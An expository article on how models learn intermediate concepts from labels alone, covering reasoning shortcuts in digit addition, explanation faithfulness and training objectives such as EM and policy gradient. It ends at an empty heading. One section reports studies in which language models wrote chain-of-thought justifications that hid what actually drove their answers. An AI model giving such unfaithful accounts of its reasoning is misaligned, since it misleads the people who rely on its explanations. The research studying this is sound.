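# Learning the Reasons Behind Labels from Partial Supervision

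## What it means to recover the reason behind a label

Much of machine learning consists of fitting a model, a program with adjustable numbers, to examples of inputs and their labels, such as an X-ray and a diagnosis, or a dashcam picture and the decision to stop. Each label has a reason, such as something the radiologist saw in the lung or a red light the driver saw. Training data usually include the label but not the reason, largely because annotating reasons is expensive. Some models still have an explicit step between input and label that should hold the reason, but they learn this step only through its effect on the label. Researchers study whether the step comes to hold the real reason or just something that happens to give the same labels.

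### Adding two handwritten digits

The standard small test case is digit addition. In the *DeepProbLog* version (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018), the input is a pair of pictures from MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits, and the label is the sum of the two digits. For example, a picture of a 4 next to a picture of a 5 has the label 9, but the training data doesn't include labels for the individual digits.

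They compared two designs. One was an ordinary image network that took both pictures at once and classified them directly as one of the 19 possible sums, from 0 to 18. The other used a network to classify each picture as a digit, then added the digits with a fixed rule. The design with the addition rule learned faster and scored higher on the sums. After training on single digits, it could also add three-digit numbers, though somewhat less accurately because errors compound. The direct network could not handle inputs of a different length.

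The digit classifier can get every sum right without having learned the digits. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), illustrates this with a training set of two examples: a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the label 5. A classifier that gets every digit right gets both sums right. So does one that classifies every 4 as a 3, every 5 as a 6, every 3 as a 1 and every 2 as a 4, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. More training on these two examples cannot separate the two classifiers, since both already fit them perfectly.

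Two examples make a toy, but the effect survives in larger experiments. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, trained models on only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, eight with both digits even and eight with both odd. This choice lets a model exchange the meanings of even and odd digits and keep every sum. They tried three ways of coupling the network to the addition rule and measured the F1 score, a measure of classification quality on which 100 is perfect. On the sums the three methods scored 99.3, 98.1 and 85.1. On the digits none scored above 0.3. Random guessing would get around 10, so these classifiers had learned something systematic, and it was wrong. (Pairs of identical digits would have helped: if the same classifier reads both pictures, two 4s can only make 8 when it calls each of them a 4.)

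Labels alone are sometimes enough, though. Manhaeve and colleagues also trained a model on a game in which a player tosses a coin and draws a ball from each of two urns. The player wins if the balls have the same colour, or if the coin shows heads and at least one ball is red. The model received an image representing the coin, the colour values of the balls, and the outcome. After five passes through 256 games, it predicted all 64 test games correctly, and its networks had learned to distinguish heads from tails and the colours from one another without any labelled coins or balls. Swapping heads and tails would have made the predictions worse in this game, because only heads helps a player win.

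### Input, latent variable, label

The input is x and the label is y. The latent variable z is a quantity that the model uses to get from x to y, and its value is not given in the training data. In digit addition, x is the two pictures, z is the two digits, and y is their sum. A latent variable with a human-readable meaning, such as "red light" or "the digit 4", is called a concept.

The concept extractor is the part of the model that maps x to z, and the inference rule is the part that maps z to y. A neural extractor followed by a logical or arithmetic rule is a neuro-symbolic predictor. The scheme also covers cases that fit it less neatly. For a question about a table, z might be a short program that computes the answer. For a film review with a star rating, z might be the few words that justify the rating. For a language model, z might be the text it writes before its final answer.

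An extractor normally gives probabilities, so the model has to add up all the ways of reaching a label:

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(y | z) · p(z | x)

This sum, evaluated at the correct label, is the marginal likelihood. Suppose the extractor gives the left picture a 90% chance of being a 3 and a 10% chance of being an 8, and the right picture an 80% chance of being a 2 and a 20% chance of being a 7. The digits then add up to 5 with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. They add up to 10 as either 3 + 7 or 8 + 2, with probability 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26, and to 15 with the remaining probability of 0.02.

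Now suppose the training label is 10. Given that label, the pair (3, 7) has probability 0.18 / 0.26, or about 69%, and the pair (8, 2) has the other 31%. This distribution over z given the input and the label is the posterior. The label narrows z to two pairs but doesn't determine which is correct. Training raises p(y | x), and putting more probability on either pair does that.

A model that maps x directly to y, with no z, can produce exactly the same p(y | x) as a model that goes through z. Cho (2024), in *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning*, points out that many different generating processes lead to the same conditional distribution, and gives two small examples. In one process, the input x feeds two intermediate quantities, x + a and x + b, each with random noise of variance 1, and the output is their sum plus noise of variance 1. In the other, x feeds a single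 intermediate quantity, 2x + a + b, with noise of variance 2, and the output adds noise of variance 1. Both processes give a normal distribution with mean 2x + a + b and variance 3. (The printed version drops a factor of two, restored here.) Someone who sees only x and y therefore can't tell whether there were two intermediate quantities or one, however much data they collect.

Cho concludes that latent variables in general may or may not correspond to anything in the process behind the data, and that they are often best thought of as a way to make a network more expressive. In models with concepts, the latent variables are meant to have specific meanings. The inference rule treats z as digits, and a programmer has given its slots names like "left digit" and "right digit", but the names don't guarantee that the slots will represent those digits. The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues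 notes that a network with separate slots for the two digits could use the left slots for the right-hand picture and the other way round, since addition gives the same result in either order. In digit addition, the rule is at least fixed in advance, which limits what z can mean. When the model has to learn the rule as well, even that constraint is missing.

### What the supervision leaves out

Partial supervision means that the training data give the labels but give the latent variable never, or only sometimes. It comes in several degrees.

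In the case with the least supervision, nobody observes z. Similarly, a pupil whose maths textbook gives only final answers can check the result of every exercise but not the method. Standard digit addition and the game with the coin and the balls are both examples of this case.

Some data sets include z for only a few examples. A hospital may have thousands of scans with a diagnosis, of which a radiologist has outlined the lesion on a few dozen. In *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023) analyse this arrangement, where some examples have complete concept labels and the rest have none.

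The data may also record only part of z. A car's log might note whether the traffic light was red in every camera frame, but never whether a pedestrian was in the road. These gaps can combine, so that only some concepts are labelled, and only on some frames. They also differ in what they leave the learner without, since a thousand frames with only the traffic light labelled provide no labelled examples of "pedestrian".

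### Shortcuts

A model can also go wrong without any explicit z, by relying on a shortcut, which is a pattern that predicts the training labels but did not produce them. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) treats many such cases as one phenomenon. In a well-known case, a classifier detected pneumonia well on X-rays from the hospitals that supplied its training data but surprisingly badly on X-rays from other hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token that appeared on the image. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, the hospital helped predict the diagnosis.

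Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that does well on new examples from the same distribution as the training data but fails on examples from a different distribution (out-of-distribution examples). To show why ordinary testing doesn't detect shortcuts, they built a small data set of pictures of stars and moons. The stars are always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons are always in the other two. The pictures can be sorted correctly in at least three ways, by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three also work perfectly on any test set with the same layout. A simple network trained on these pictures classified them by location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes could appear anywhere.

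The misread digits are a related problem. The classifier may use the right pen strokes to tell the digits apart but still assign them the wrong values. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut, which is a wrong assignment of concepts from which the inference rule still produces every training label. Searching the image for a suspicious token would not reveal the error, because the image contains none.

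### Correct, faithful, plausible

The reason given for a model's prediction can be correct, faithful or plausible, and these are separate properties. A correct reason matches what produced the label, a faithful reason is what caused the model's prediction, and a plausible reason convinces a person. A faithful reason can be incorrect, because the model may have relied on something other than what produced the label. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers often conflate faithfulness with plausibility, and they described a case where the confusion does harm. A judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. An explanation that is convincing but unfaithful may then be the worst possible outcome.

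The digit misreader shows that a stated reason can be faithful without being correct or believable. Given a 4 and a 5, it outputs 9 and states the reason "3 plus 6". This reason is faithful because the addition rule received only a 3 and a 6, but it is incorrect, and nobody looking at the pictures would believe it. Whether people believe an incorrect reason can depend on whether they saw the input. If a car stops for a pedestrian and reports a red light, a passenger can see that the report is wrong, but an engineer reading the log a week later may well accept it.

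Language models can show plausibility without the other two. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments on chain of thought, the text that a language model writes before its final answer. In one early experiment, Turpin and colleagues rearranged multiple-choice questions so that the correct option was always in the same position. The older models GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position, but their written reasoning never mentioned position. Biases towards wrong answers cut accuracy by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks, and the models still wrote detailed justifications of the wrong answers. Later models did somewhat better, but still not well. When researchers planted an answer in the prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The review also cites a caution that such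 tests can overstate unfaithfulness, so the exact rates deserve less weight than the existence of the effect.

A reason that is correct, but neither convincing nor the basis for the model's prediction, is harder to find in practice, so this example is constructed. Suppose the direct network for digit addition, which predicts the sum without first identifying the digits, is paired with a separate text generator trained on human explanations. Given a sloppy 4 that looks like a 9 and a clear 5, the network outputs 9, and the generator adds "because 4 plus 5 is 9". This is the true reason for the label, but the network did not use it, and a person who sees a 9 and a 5 will reject it. Barez and colleagues describe the nearest measured case. When asked how it had worked out 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the school method of carrying the one. Analysis of its internal activity found features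 for addition working alongside something like a lookup table for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60", which the description left out. The school method correctly and convincingly explains why the answer is 95, but it is at best an incomplete account of what the model did.

Each property needs a different test. To test correctness, one compares z with the true concepts, which must be labelled for at least a test set. To test plausibility, one asks people to judge the stated reason. To test faithfulness, one changes the stated reason and checks whether the prediction changes. If a step in the reasoning can be negated without changing the answer, the answer did not depend on that step. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could already tell how the model reasons would not need the explanation.

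Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against judging an explanation's faithfulness by how much it helps users. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Even the intervention tests only approximate faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) states that researchers still assess faithfulness through proxies, whose results can vary with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree therefore seems sensible.

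How much wrong concepts matter depends on what the model is for. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues say that wrong concepts matter little to someone who only wants accurate labels on familiar data, but can cause problems when the concepts are reused elsewhere. Their example is a car that confuses red lights and pedestrians with each other. On ordinary roads it still stops whenever it should, because both require stopping. But if the same concept extractor is used in an ambulance, with an added rule to ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on during an emergency even when there are people in the road.

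Under what conditions does fitting the labels recover z? And what does success or failure imply about a model's explanations and its behaviour on new data?

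## Training a model whose intermediate step is never observed

When nobody has labelled z, a training algorithm can only adjust the model's parameters to make the correct label more probable. For each training example, it tries to raise the logarithm of the marginal likelihood:

log p(y | x) = log Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The inference rule now takes x as well as z, because a program needs the table it runs on. If the rule is fixed and deterministic, p(y | x, z) is 1 for every z that gives the correct label and 0 for every other z.

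### How the label distributes credit

Training moves the parameters along the gradient, the direction in which the objective rises fastest. Differentiating the logarithm gives 1 / p(y | x) times the derivative of the sum, and the derivative of any probability equals that probability times the derivative of its logarithm. Together these give

∇ log p(y | x) = Σ_z [p(z | x) · p(y | x, z) / p(y | x)] · ∇ log [p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)]

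By Bayes' rule, the first bracket is the posterior, p(z | x, y). The update therefore treats each z as if an annotator had supplied it, but weights it by its posterior probability. This weight is higher when z explains the known label well and when the model already gave z a high probability.

*A Discrete Hard EM Approach for Weakly Supervised Question Answering* (Min, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the label is a number and z is the equation that produces it. A question about an American football report asks how many yards longer Rob Bironas's longest field goal was than John Carney's only one. The answer is 4, because Bironas kicked one from 40 yards and Carney from 36. The equation 41 − 37 also gives 4, but it subtracts the length of a field goal from that of a touchdown pass. It is therefore a spurious program, one that returns the right answer without expressing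 the question's meaning. The equation 37 − 36 uses one of Bironas's shorter kicks and gives the wrong answer.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that these are the only three candidates and that the model gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The probability of the right answer is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. Dividing the first two probabilities by 0.4 gives their posterior probabilities, 0.25 and 0.75, and the third candidate's posterior probability is 0. Models usually compute the original probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates each candidate's score, called a logit, and divides by the sum of the exponentials. The gradient on each logit is then the posterior probability minus the current probability.

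| | 40 − 36 (correct) | 41 − 37 (spurious) | 37 − 36 (wrong answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before seeing the label | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Posterior given the answer 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Gradient on the logit | +0.15 | +0.45 | −0.60 |

The gradient for the spurious program's logit is three times the gradient for the correct one's, only because the spurious program started out three times as probable. If the algorithm adds these gradients to the logits once, the probabilities become about 0.13, 0.51 and 0.36. The chance of a right answer rises from 40% to 64%, and the spurious program becomes four times as probable as the correct one.

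More steps on this question alone widen the gap further. *Towards Unbiased Exploration in Partial Label Learning* (Zombori, Rissaki et al., 2023) proves that for a one-layer softmax model and a single training example, gradient descent on this objective ends with all the probability on the acceptable option that was most likely at the start, or shared among the options exactly tied for most likely. The correct program's probability would rise at first and then fall to zero.

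Training on many questions at once can prevent this. In *From Language to Programs*, Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017) trained a model to turn instructions into programs that rearrange a small scene of people, with the resulting scenes as labels. If several instructions mention a yellow hat, the program that looks for a yellow hat works for all of them, while the spurious programs follow no consistent pattern. Across examples, the updates towards the correct reading add up and the others may cancel.

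But even when the examples together determine the answer, the model may not learn it. Zombori and colleagues built a toy problem in which the same input appears twice, once with A or B acceptable and once with A or C acceptable, so only A fits both. They started the model with most of its probability on B and C. With 10 possible outputs, a model trained on the marginal likelihood failed to learn A in 6 of 30 trials. With 100 outputs, it failed in all 10 trials.

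### Expectation-maximisation

Expectation-maximisation (EM) is the classic way to train a model with a latent variable. It alternates between two steps. The E-step uses the current parameters to compute the posterior over z for every training example. The M-step refits the parameters, treating each example as a set of fully labelled examples weighted by that posterior.

On the football question, the E-step gives the three programs posterior probabilities of 0.25, 0.75 and 0. If the model could set its three probabilities freely, the M-step would set them to those values, and the model would always give the right answer after one round. The ratio of the correct program to the spurious one would then stay at 1 to 3, because every later E-step would return the same posterior. In practice, one network serves all the questions, so the M-step is a compromise between them, and most implementations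 take only a few gradient steps before recomputing the posterior. The first gradient step after recomputing the posterior is the same as a gradient step on the log marginal likelihood.

EM takes a lot of computation when z has many possible values, because the E-step sums over all of them. Digit addition has only 100 pairs, so the sum is easy to compute. In one of the three domains that Guu and colleagues used, there are more than 10^15 well-formed programs. They approximated the sum with beam search, which builds programs piece by piece and keeps only a fixed number of the most probable partial programs at each stage. If the correct program begins with an improbable piece, beam search drops it, and the update gives it no weight.

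### Keeping only the best candidate

Hard EM picks the most probable z among those that give the correct label, then trains on it as if it were the true one. This replaces the posterior with a single guess, and in effect replaces the sum in the objective with a maximum.

Min and colleagues gave two reasons to prefer the hard version to training on the sum. A model can maximise the sum by putting its probability on any subset of the acceptable solutions, although usually only one of them is right. The sum also doesn't match how the model is used, because at test time the model outputs only its most probable solution. For each question, they listed in advance all the solutions of a limited form that give the answer. On WikiSQL, a set of questions about tables, the hard version answered 83.9% of test questions correctly, compared with 70.5% for the version trained on the sum. On numerical questions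 about texts, the hard version raised the score from 39.7% to 52.8% with one network and from 43.8% to 45.0% with another.

The model also mostly found the right programs. For 88.5% of the 7,110 WikiSQL development questions it answered correctly, it produced exactly the query a human annotator had written, though it had never trained on those queries. Some of the remaining queries were also correct, and some were spurious.

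On the football question, however, hard EM would start badly. The most probable acceptable equation is 41 − 37, so the algorithm treats it as correct. The gradients on the logits become −0.10, +0.70 and −0.60, and the correct program's logit now falls. In the experiment by Min and colleagues, the model began with low and roughly equal probabilities for the acceptable equations. During training it came to give 40 − 36 more probability than the others, presumably because other questions supported that reading. They also used the ordinary sum for part of the training to avoid fixing on bad early guesses.

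Hard updates alone may not explain the WikiSQL result. The system by Min and colleagues scored 84.4% on the development set. An earlier hard EM system, which searched for programs during training instead of listing them beforehand, scored 70.2%. The two systems used different networks, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the complete list of candidates mattered too.

### The variational lower bound

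If the exact posterior is too expensive, the algorithm can use an approximation q(z), usually the output of a second network that sees both the input and the label. For any q,

log p(y | x) ≥ Σ_z q(z) · log [p(z | x) · p(y | x, z) / q(z)]

The right-hand side is the variational lower bound. It is lower than the left-hand side by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to the posterior, which measures how far apart the two distributions are and is zero only when they are equal. Variational training raises the bound by adjusting both the model and q.

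EM and hard EM both fit this scheme. An exact E-step sets q to the posterior, which makes the bound equal to the true objective. Hard EM restricts q to a single value of z. On the football question, the true objective is log 0.4, or about −0.92. Splitting q equally between the two acceptable equations gives a bound of −1.06, while putting all of it on the spurious equation, 41 − 37, gives log 0.3, or −1.20. The equal split therefore gives a tighter bound than the hard assignment and puts more probability on the correct equation. The posterior gives the tightest bound, but it puts 75% of the probability on the spurious equation.

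The second network adds computation and is hard to train when z is discrete. With a deterministic rule, the bound is minus infinity if q gives any probability to a z with the wrong answer. *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) describes a further difficulty for language models. It is easy to compute the probability of a complete chain of thought and its answer, but hard to sample a chain from the posterior word by word, because the right probability for the first word depends on everything that could follow.

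Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, tried a related method, reweighted wake-sleep, which also trains a second network to propose chains of thought given the question and the answer. In some runs the chains shrank until they were empty. With more careful tuning the chains stayed long, but the proposing network then imitated the original model almost to the end and pasted in the correct answer, whether or not it followed from the preceding text. These chains explain the label perfectly in the sense the objective uses, since the answer is written at the end of them. (Phan and colleagues went on to sample chains from the posterior by another route.)

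### Policy gradient

Reinforcement learning approaches the same problem by trial and error. The model samples a z from p(z | x), the rule computes an answer, and the model receives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The simplest policy-gradient algorithm, REINFORCE, then raises the log-probability of the rewarded samples. It needs no list of candidates or second network, and the rule can be any runnable program.

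Guu and colleagues point out how close this is to the marginal likelihood. The expected reward on one question is the total probability of the z that give the right answer, which is p(y | x) itself. Policy gradient therefore raises p(y | x), while maximum likelihood raises its logarithm, and the two gradients differ only by a factor:

∇ p(y | x) = p(y | x) · ∇ log p(y | x)

On the football question, p(y | x) is 0.4, so the policy gradient is +0.06, +0.18 and −0.24. The direction is the same, and the spurious program still has a 3-to-1 advantage.

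The factor matters when a model trains on questions of different difficulty. If the probabilities of the three equations were 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, the posterior would still be 0.25, 0.75 and 0. The likelihood gradient would be about +0.25, +0.75 and −1, and the policy gradient would be 250 times smaller. A question that the model almost never answers correctly therefore has almost no influence on the policy-gradient update, and Phan and colleagues warn that the model may not learn to answer such questions.

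Sampling makes this worse because a model with a success rate of 0.004 needs 250 attempts on average to find one right answer, and has nothing to reinforce until then. *Policy Shaping and Generalized Update Equations for Semantic Parsing from Denotations* (2018) gives this as a reason why learning can be slow in large program spaces, and why researchers sometimes bias the sampling towards programs that earn rewards.

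*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the relation between the two objectives more exact by expanding the logarithm:

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)² / 2 + (1 − p)³ / 3 + …]

Here (1 − p)^k is the probability that k independent attempts all fail. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term of the series, but the later terms matter most when p is small. The proposed remedy is a one-line code change that divides the sum of the rewarded gradients by the number of successful samples instead of the total number of samples. The update then includes more terms of the series as the algorithm draws more samples. GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm widely used for language models, weights each question by 1 / √(p(1 − p)), which falls between the weights used by ordinary reinforcement learning and maximum likelihood. At a success rate of 0.004, GRPO's weight is about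 16, compared with 1 for ordinary reinforcement learning and 250 for maximum likelihood.

One experiment in that work isolates the effect of the objective by training the same image classifier on the same labels with different objectives. The task had no hidden reasoning step, so maximum likelihood was easy to compute exactly. Maximum likelihood improved steadily, while REINFORCE made no meaningful progress from its low starting accuracy, even with many samples per image. The modified algorithm came close to maximum likelihood once it had enough samples. Results on programs are similar but more mixed. In early experiments for *Learning from Executions for Semantic Parsing* (2021), reinforcement learning had trouble converging, while marginal likelihood did not. Guu and colleagues found that REINFORCE learned nothing without added random exploration. With it, REINFORCE did slightly better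 than marginal likelihood with ordinary beam search in two of three domains.

Giving hard questions more weight is also risky when z is hidden. If the model gets a question right once in 250 attempts, a spurious program may well have reached the right answer by chance, and maximum likelihood trains on it with full weight. The logarithm corrects the balance between questions, but not the balance between correct and spurious programs within a question.

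### Limiting the advantage of likely programs

Guu and colleagues tried to correct that second balance. An average of at least 1,600 programs per example led to the right final scene, but almost none expressed the meaning of the instructions. Short programs had an early advantage, because a model that chooses each piece nearly at random is far more likely to complete a short program than a long one. If one of these spurious programs is 100 times as probable as the correct one, it receives about 99% of the update, which makes the model more likely to find it again in the next search.

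Adding randomness to beam search lets it sometimes keep an improbable partial program. In the domain with the most complex programs, this raised accuracy on sequences of five instructions from 20.1% to 33.5% with the same beam size. Making the ordinary beam four times as large instead lowered accuracy to 13.9%.

The second change, the "meritocratic" update, flattens the posterior before using it as a weight. It raises each posterior probability to a power β between 0 and 1, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Setting β = 1 leaves the posterior unchanged, while β = 0 gives equal weight to every program that produces the right answer. On the football question, β = 0 gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the correct program now gains more than the spurious one because its probability starts lower. Zombori and colleagues later designed the Libra-loss, an objective that raises the logits of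 all acceptable options by the same amount and so preserves the ratios between their probabilities.

| Update on the football question | 40 − 36 (correct) | 41 − 37 (spurious) | 37 − 36 (wrong answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log marginal likelihood | +0.15 | +0.45 | −0.60 |
| Expected reward | +0.06 | +0.18 | −0.24 |
| Hard EM | −0.10 | +0.70 | −0.60 |
| Meritocratic update, β = 0 | +0.40 | +0.20 | −0.60 |
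| Libra-loss | +0.50 | +0.50 | −1.00 |

Equal weights raised accuracy from 33.5% to 42.4% in the domain with the most complex programs, but lowered it from 34.3% to 23.5% in another and from 48.3% to 46.3% in the third. This mixed result is not surprising. The meritocratic update has no way to recognise the correct program. It keeps improbable candidates in play long enough for other examples to support them, and it ignores what the model has already learned about which candidates are good. Guu and colleagues suggest starting with a low β and raising it as the model becomes more reliable. (Other researchers remove spurious programs by running the candidates on further tables.)

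### Separate distributions for explaining and predicting

During training, a model with a latent variable z should represent uncertainty about z, since several values may explain the label. At test time, it should predict one label and often one value of z. Kumar, Packer and Koller (2012), in *Modeling Latent Variable Uncertainty for Loss-based Learning*, argued that one distribution cannot do both well. EM averages over z and never trains the model to predict a single accurate value. The latent support vector machine, a popular alternative at the time, selects a single value during training, much as hard EM does, which makes it sensitive to noise.

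They used two distributions. One gives probabilities for the unobserved step z when both the input and the label are known, and is used only in training. The other uses only the input and outputs a single prediction of the label and z together. Training brings the two into agreement by minimising the expected loss between the prediction and values of z drawn from the first distribution, minus a fraction of the expected loss between two independent draws from that distribution. The user chooses the loss, so it can measure how far off a predicted z is. For example, if z is a box around an animal in a photograph, the loss can depend on how much two boxes overlap. The first distribution concentrates around the predicted z when the predicted label is right and spreads out when it is wrong.

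They tested this on photographs of six kinds of mammal, training only on the animal's name and treating its location as z. When both the name and the box had to be exactly right, the error was 47.8%, compared with 64.8% for the latent support vector machine. With the less strict overlap loss, the figures were 42.3 and 44.9, and the difference was not statistically significant. On a larger set of photographs of people performing ten actions, the method was significantly better on both measures. The experiments compared it only with methods that commit to a single z during training, so they support keeping the uncertainty but do not test the criticism of EM. Hard EM also commits to a single z, yet it later succeeded on questions about tables, so which treatment of uncertainty works better probably depends on the task and the candidates.

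The computation grows with the square of the number of values of z, because the second term compares every pair. With up to 350 boxes per photograph, that can mean over 120,000 pairs. The method also relies on the true z being useful for predicting the label. Kumar and colleagues note that a model could tell deer from cars by looking for roads, in which case the two distributions could agree perfectly on the road. To address this, they suggest labelling the object's location in a small fraction of the images.

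### No term for the correct reason

All these objectives depend on z only through its probability and the label it produces. Swapping the words "correct" and "spurious" in the football example would not change any equation's numbers in either table. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that any distribution that puts all its probability on rewarded outputs maximizes expected reward, even if it always produces the same output. The same holds for the marginal likelihood with a deterministic rule, since log p(y | x) reaches its maximum of zero for every such distribution.

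The objective does not specify how a model should choose among several good solutions. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) describes a language model training on a graph-colouring problem with six valid answers. As its accuracy rose, its correct outputs concentrated on one of the six. Hu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to produce random integers between 0 and 100. It learned to produce valid numbers but kept its old preference for some of them, because every valid number earned the same reward.

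In a training example from Guu and colleagues, the instruction told a man in a purple shirt and red hat to move next to another man. The model trained with ordinary beam search put a probability of 0.887 on a program that moved "person 2" to "position 2", which happened to give the right scene. The model trained with their two changes spread its probability over several programs, and the most probable one, at 0.122, was correct. The first model had the higher marginal likelihood on this example, although on test examples it referred to people only by their position and never by their clothes. On a single example, the objective does not distinguish a correct program from a spurious one that gives the same scene, so any preference for the correct program has to come from the model's initial probabilities, the limits of its architecture, or other examples that the spurious program cannot explain.

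## When labels are enough to determine the intermediate concepts

If the inference rule is known and correct, the model only has to learn the concept extractor. One can then check before training whether the labels rule out every wrong extractor, by counting the ways an extractor could misread the concepts and still produce every training label.

The first section's example of a car that confuses red lights with pedestrians is small enough to write out in full. The car's rule is to stop if the dashcam picture shows either one and to go otherwise. The table compares its extractor with another that also gets every label right.

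| Scene | Label | Extractor that swaps the concepts | Extractor that calls every hazard a red light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | Neither | Neither |
| Red light only | Stop | Pedestrian only | Red light only |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Red light only | Red light only |
| Both | Stop | Both | Red light only |

More data would not show that either extractor is wrong, because these four are the only kinds of scene and both extractors lead to the right label in all of them.

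### Shortcuts as remappings

The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues describes an extractor by a function α, which takes the true concepts g to the concepts the extractor reports. If the extractor gives probabilities, or treats two pictures of the same scene differently, α(g) is its average output over all pictures of that scene. Writing β for the inference rule, α is a reasoning shortcut if it is not the identity, if the extractor is able to learn it, and if

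β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in the training data.

The pixels drop out of the problem. What remains is a finite question about which combinations of concepts can stand in for which others.

The equation applies only to combinations that occur in training. If no training picture shows a red light and a pedestrian together, α can map that combination to anything. If α maps it incorrectly, the overview counts α as a shortcut even if it is right about every training picture, because it is not the identity.

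Some shortcuts are symmetries of the rule, like the swap in the table, but others merge different scenes, and a full count has to include both. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf, 2026) treats the relabelings that preserve the rule's output as a mathematical group, which requires every relabeling to be reversible. The swap is reversible, but the extractor in the last column is not, because it assigns the same concepts to three different scenes.

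### Counting the readings of four digits

The two training examples from earlier are a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the label 5. Suppose the same classifier reads every picture. Its readings of 4 and 5 must add up to 9, which leaves 10 possibilities, from 0 + 9 to 9 + 0. Its readings of 3 and 2 must add up to 5, which leaves 6. Any of the 10 can go with any of the 6, so 60 readings of the four digits fit the data, and 59 of them are wrong.

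Suppose we add an example with a 4 and a 3, labeled 7. If the classifier reads a 3 as t, it must now read a 2 as 5 − t, a 4 as 7 − t and a 5 as 2 + t. These are all digits when t is from 0 to 5, so 6 readings remain. The new example rules out the classifier from the first section that reads a 4 as a 3 and a 3 as a 1, because it would answer 4 instead of 7.

A fourth example, two 4s with the label 8, leaves only the true reading. The classifier has to read a 4 as 4, so t is 3, which determines how it reads the other digits.

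The pair of identical digits rules out a shortcut that the other three examples allow. In those three sums, the classifier can raise its reading of one digit by 1 and lower its reading of the other by 1, and these changes can cancel along the whole chain from 5 to 4 to 3 to 2. With two 4s, both readings move in the same direction, so the sum changes. The overview removes all the shortcuts from the same starting point with two other examples, 5 + 5 and 5 + 3.

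Even then, the data determine the values of only the four digits they contain. The classifier could read each of the other six as any of 10 values, so there are a million possible combinations.

### Exclusive-or and the effect of reading bits separately

Enough examples remove every shortcut in digit addition, but exclusive-or can still have one even with a complete training set. In the exclusive-or task, the input shows two bits, and the label is 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise.

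An extractor that sees both bits at once can report each of the four inputs as any of the four pairs, so there are 4^4 = 256 remappings. To keep the labels right, it has to report 00 and 11 as either 00 or 11, and 01 and 10 as either 01 or 10. That gives two choices for each input, or 2^4 = 16 remappings, of which 15 are shortcuts.

One of the 15 sends 00 and 11 to 00, and 01 and 10 to 01. Its first bit is always 0 and its second bit is the exclusive-or of the two original bits, so the extractor already computes the answer and the inference rule only passes it on.

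Suppose one shared function maps each bit separately to a predicted bit. There are four such functions. The two constant functions always produce a pair of equal bits, so the predicted label is always 0. The other two are the identity, which leaves each bit unchanged, and the flip, which swaps 0 and 1. The flip predicts every bit incorrectly but still gives the correct label, because flipping both bits doesn't change whether they are equal.

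For an unrestricted extractor and training data that contain every combination of concepts, a short 2023 paper by Marconato and colleagues gives a formula. If n_y combinations of concepts produce the label y, the number of remappings that fit is

Π_y n_y^(n_y)

because each of the n_y combinations can be reported as any of the n_y. In the driving task, one combination means "go" and three mean "stop", so 1 × 3^3 = 27 remappings fit. If the car also needs a green light to go, 7 of the 8 combinations of three concepts mean "stop", and the number rises to 7^7 = 823,543.

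The table gives the formula's count for complete training sets alongside the count for a shared function. Every count includes the true reading.

| Task | Remappings that fit if the extractor sees the whole input | Remappings that fit if one shared function reads each part |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or of two bits | 16 of 256 | 2 of 4 |
| Parity of three bits | 65,536 of about 16.8 million | 1 of 4 |
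| Sum of two digits | about 4.7 × 10^78 of 10^200 | 1 of 10^10 |

Parity, in the second row, is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1. Flipping all three bits changes the parity, so the flip is no longer consistent with the labels, as it was with two bits.

In digit addition, the choice of extractor determines whether there is an enormous number of shortcuts or none. The driving task cannot benefit in the same way, because a camera frame does not come divided into a light and a pedestrian, and a network that receives the whole frame can use either object for either concept. If the light detector received only the light and the pedestrian detector received only the pedestrian, the count for the driving task would also fall, from 27 to 1.

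### From counting to a guarantee

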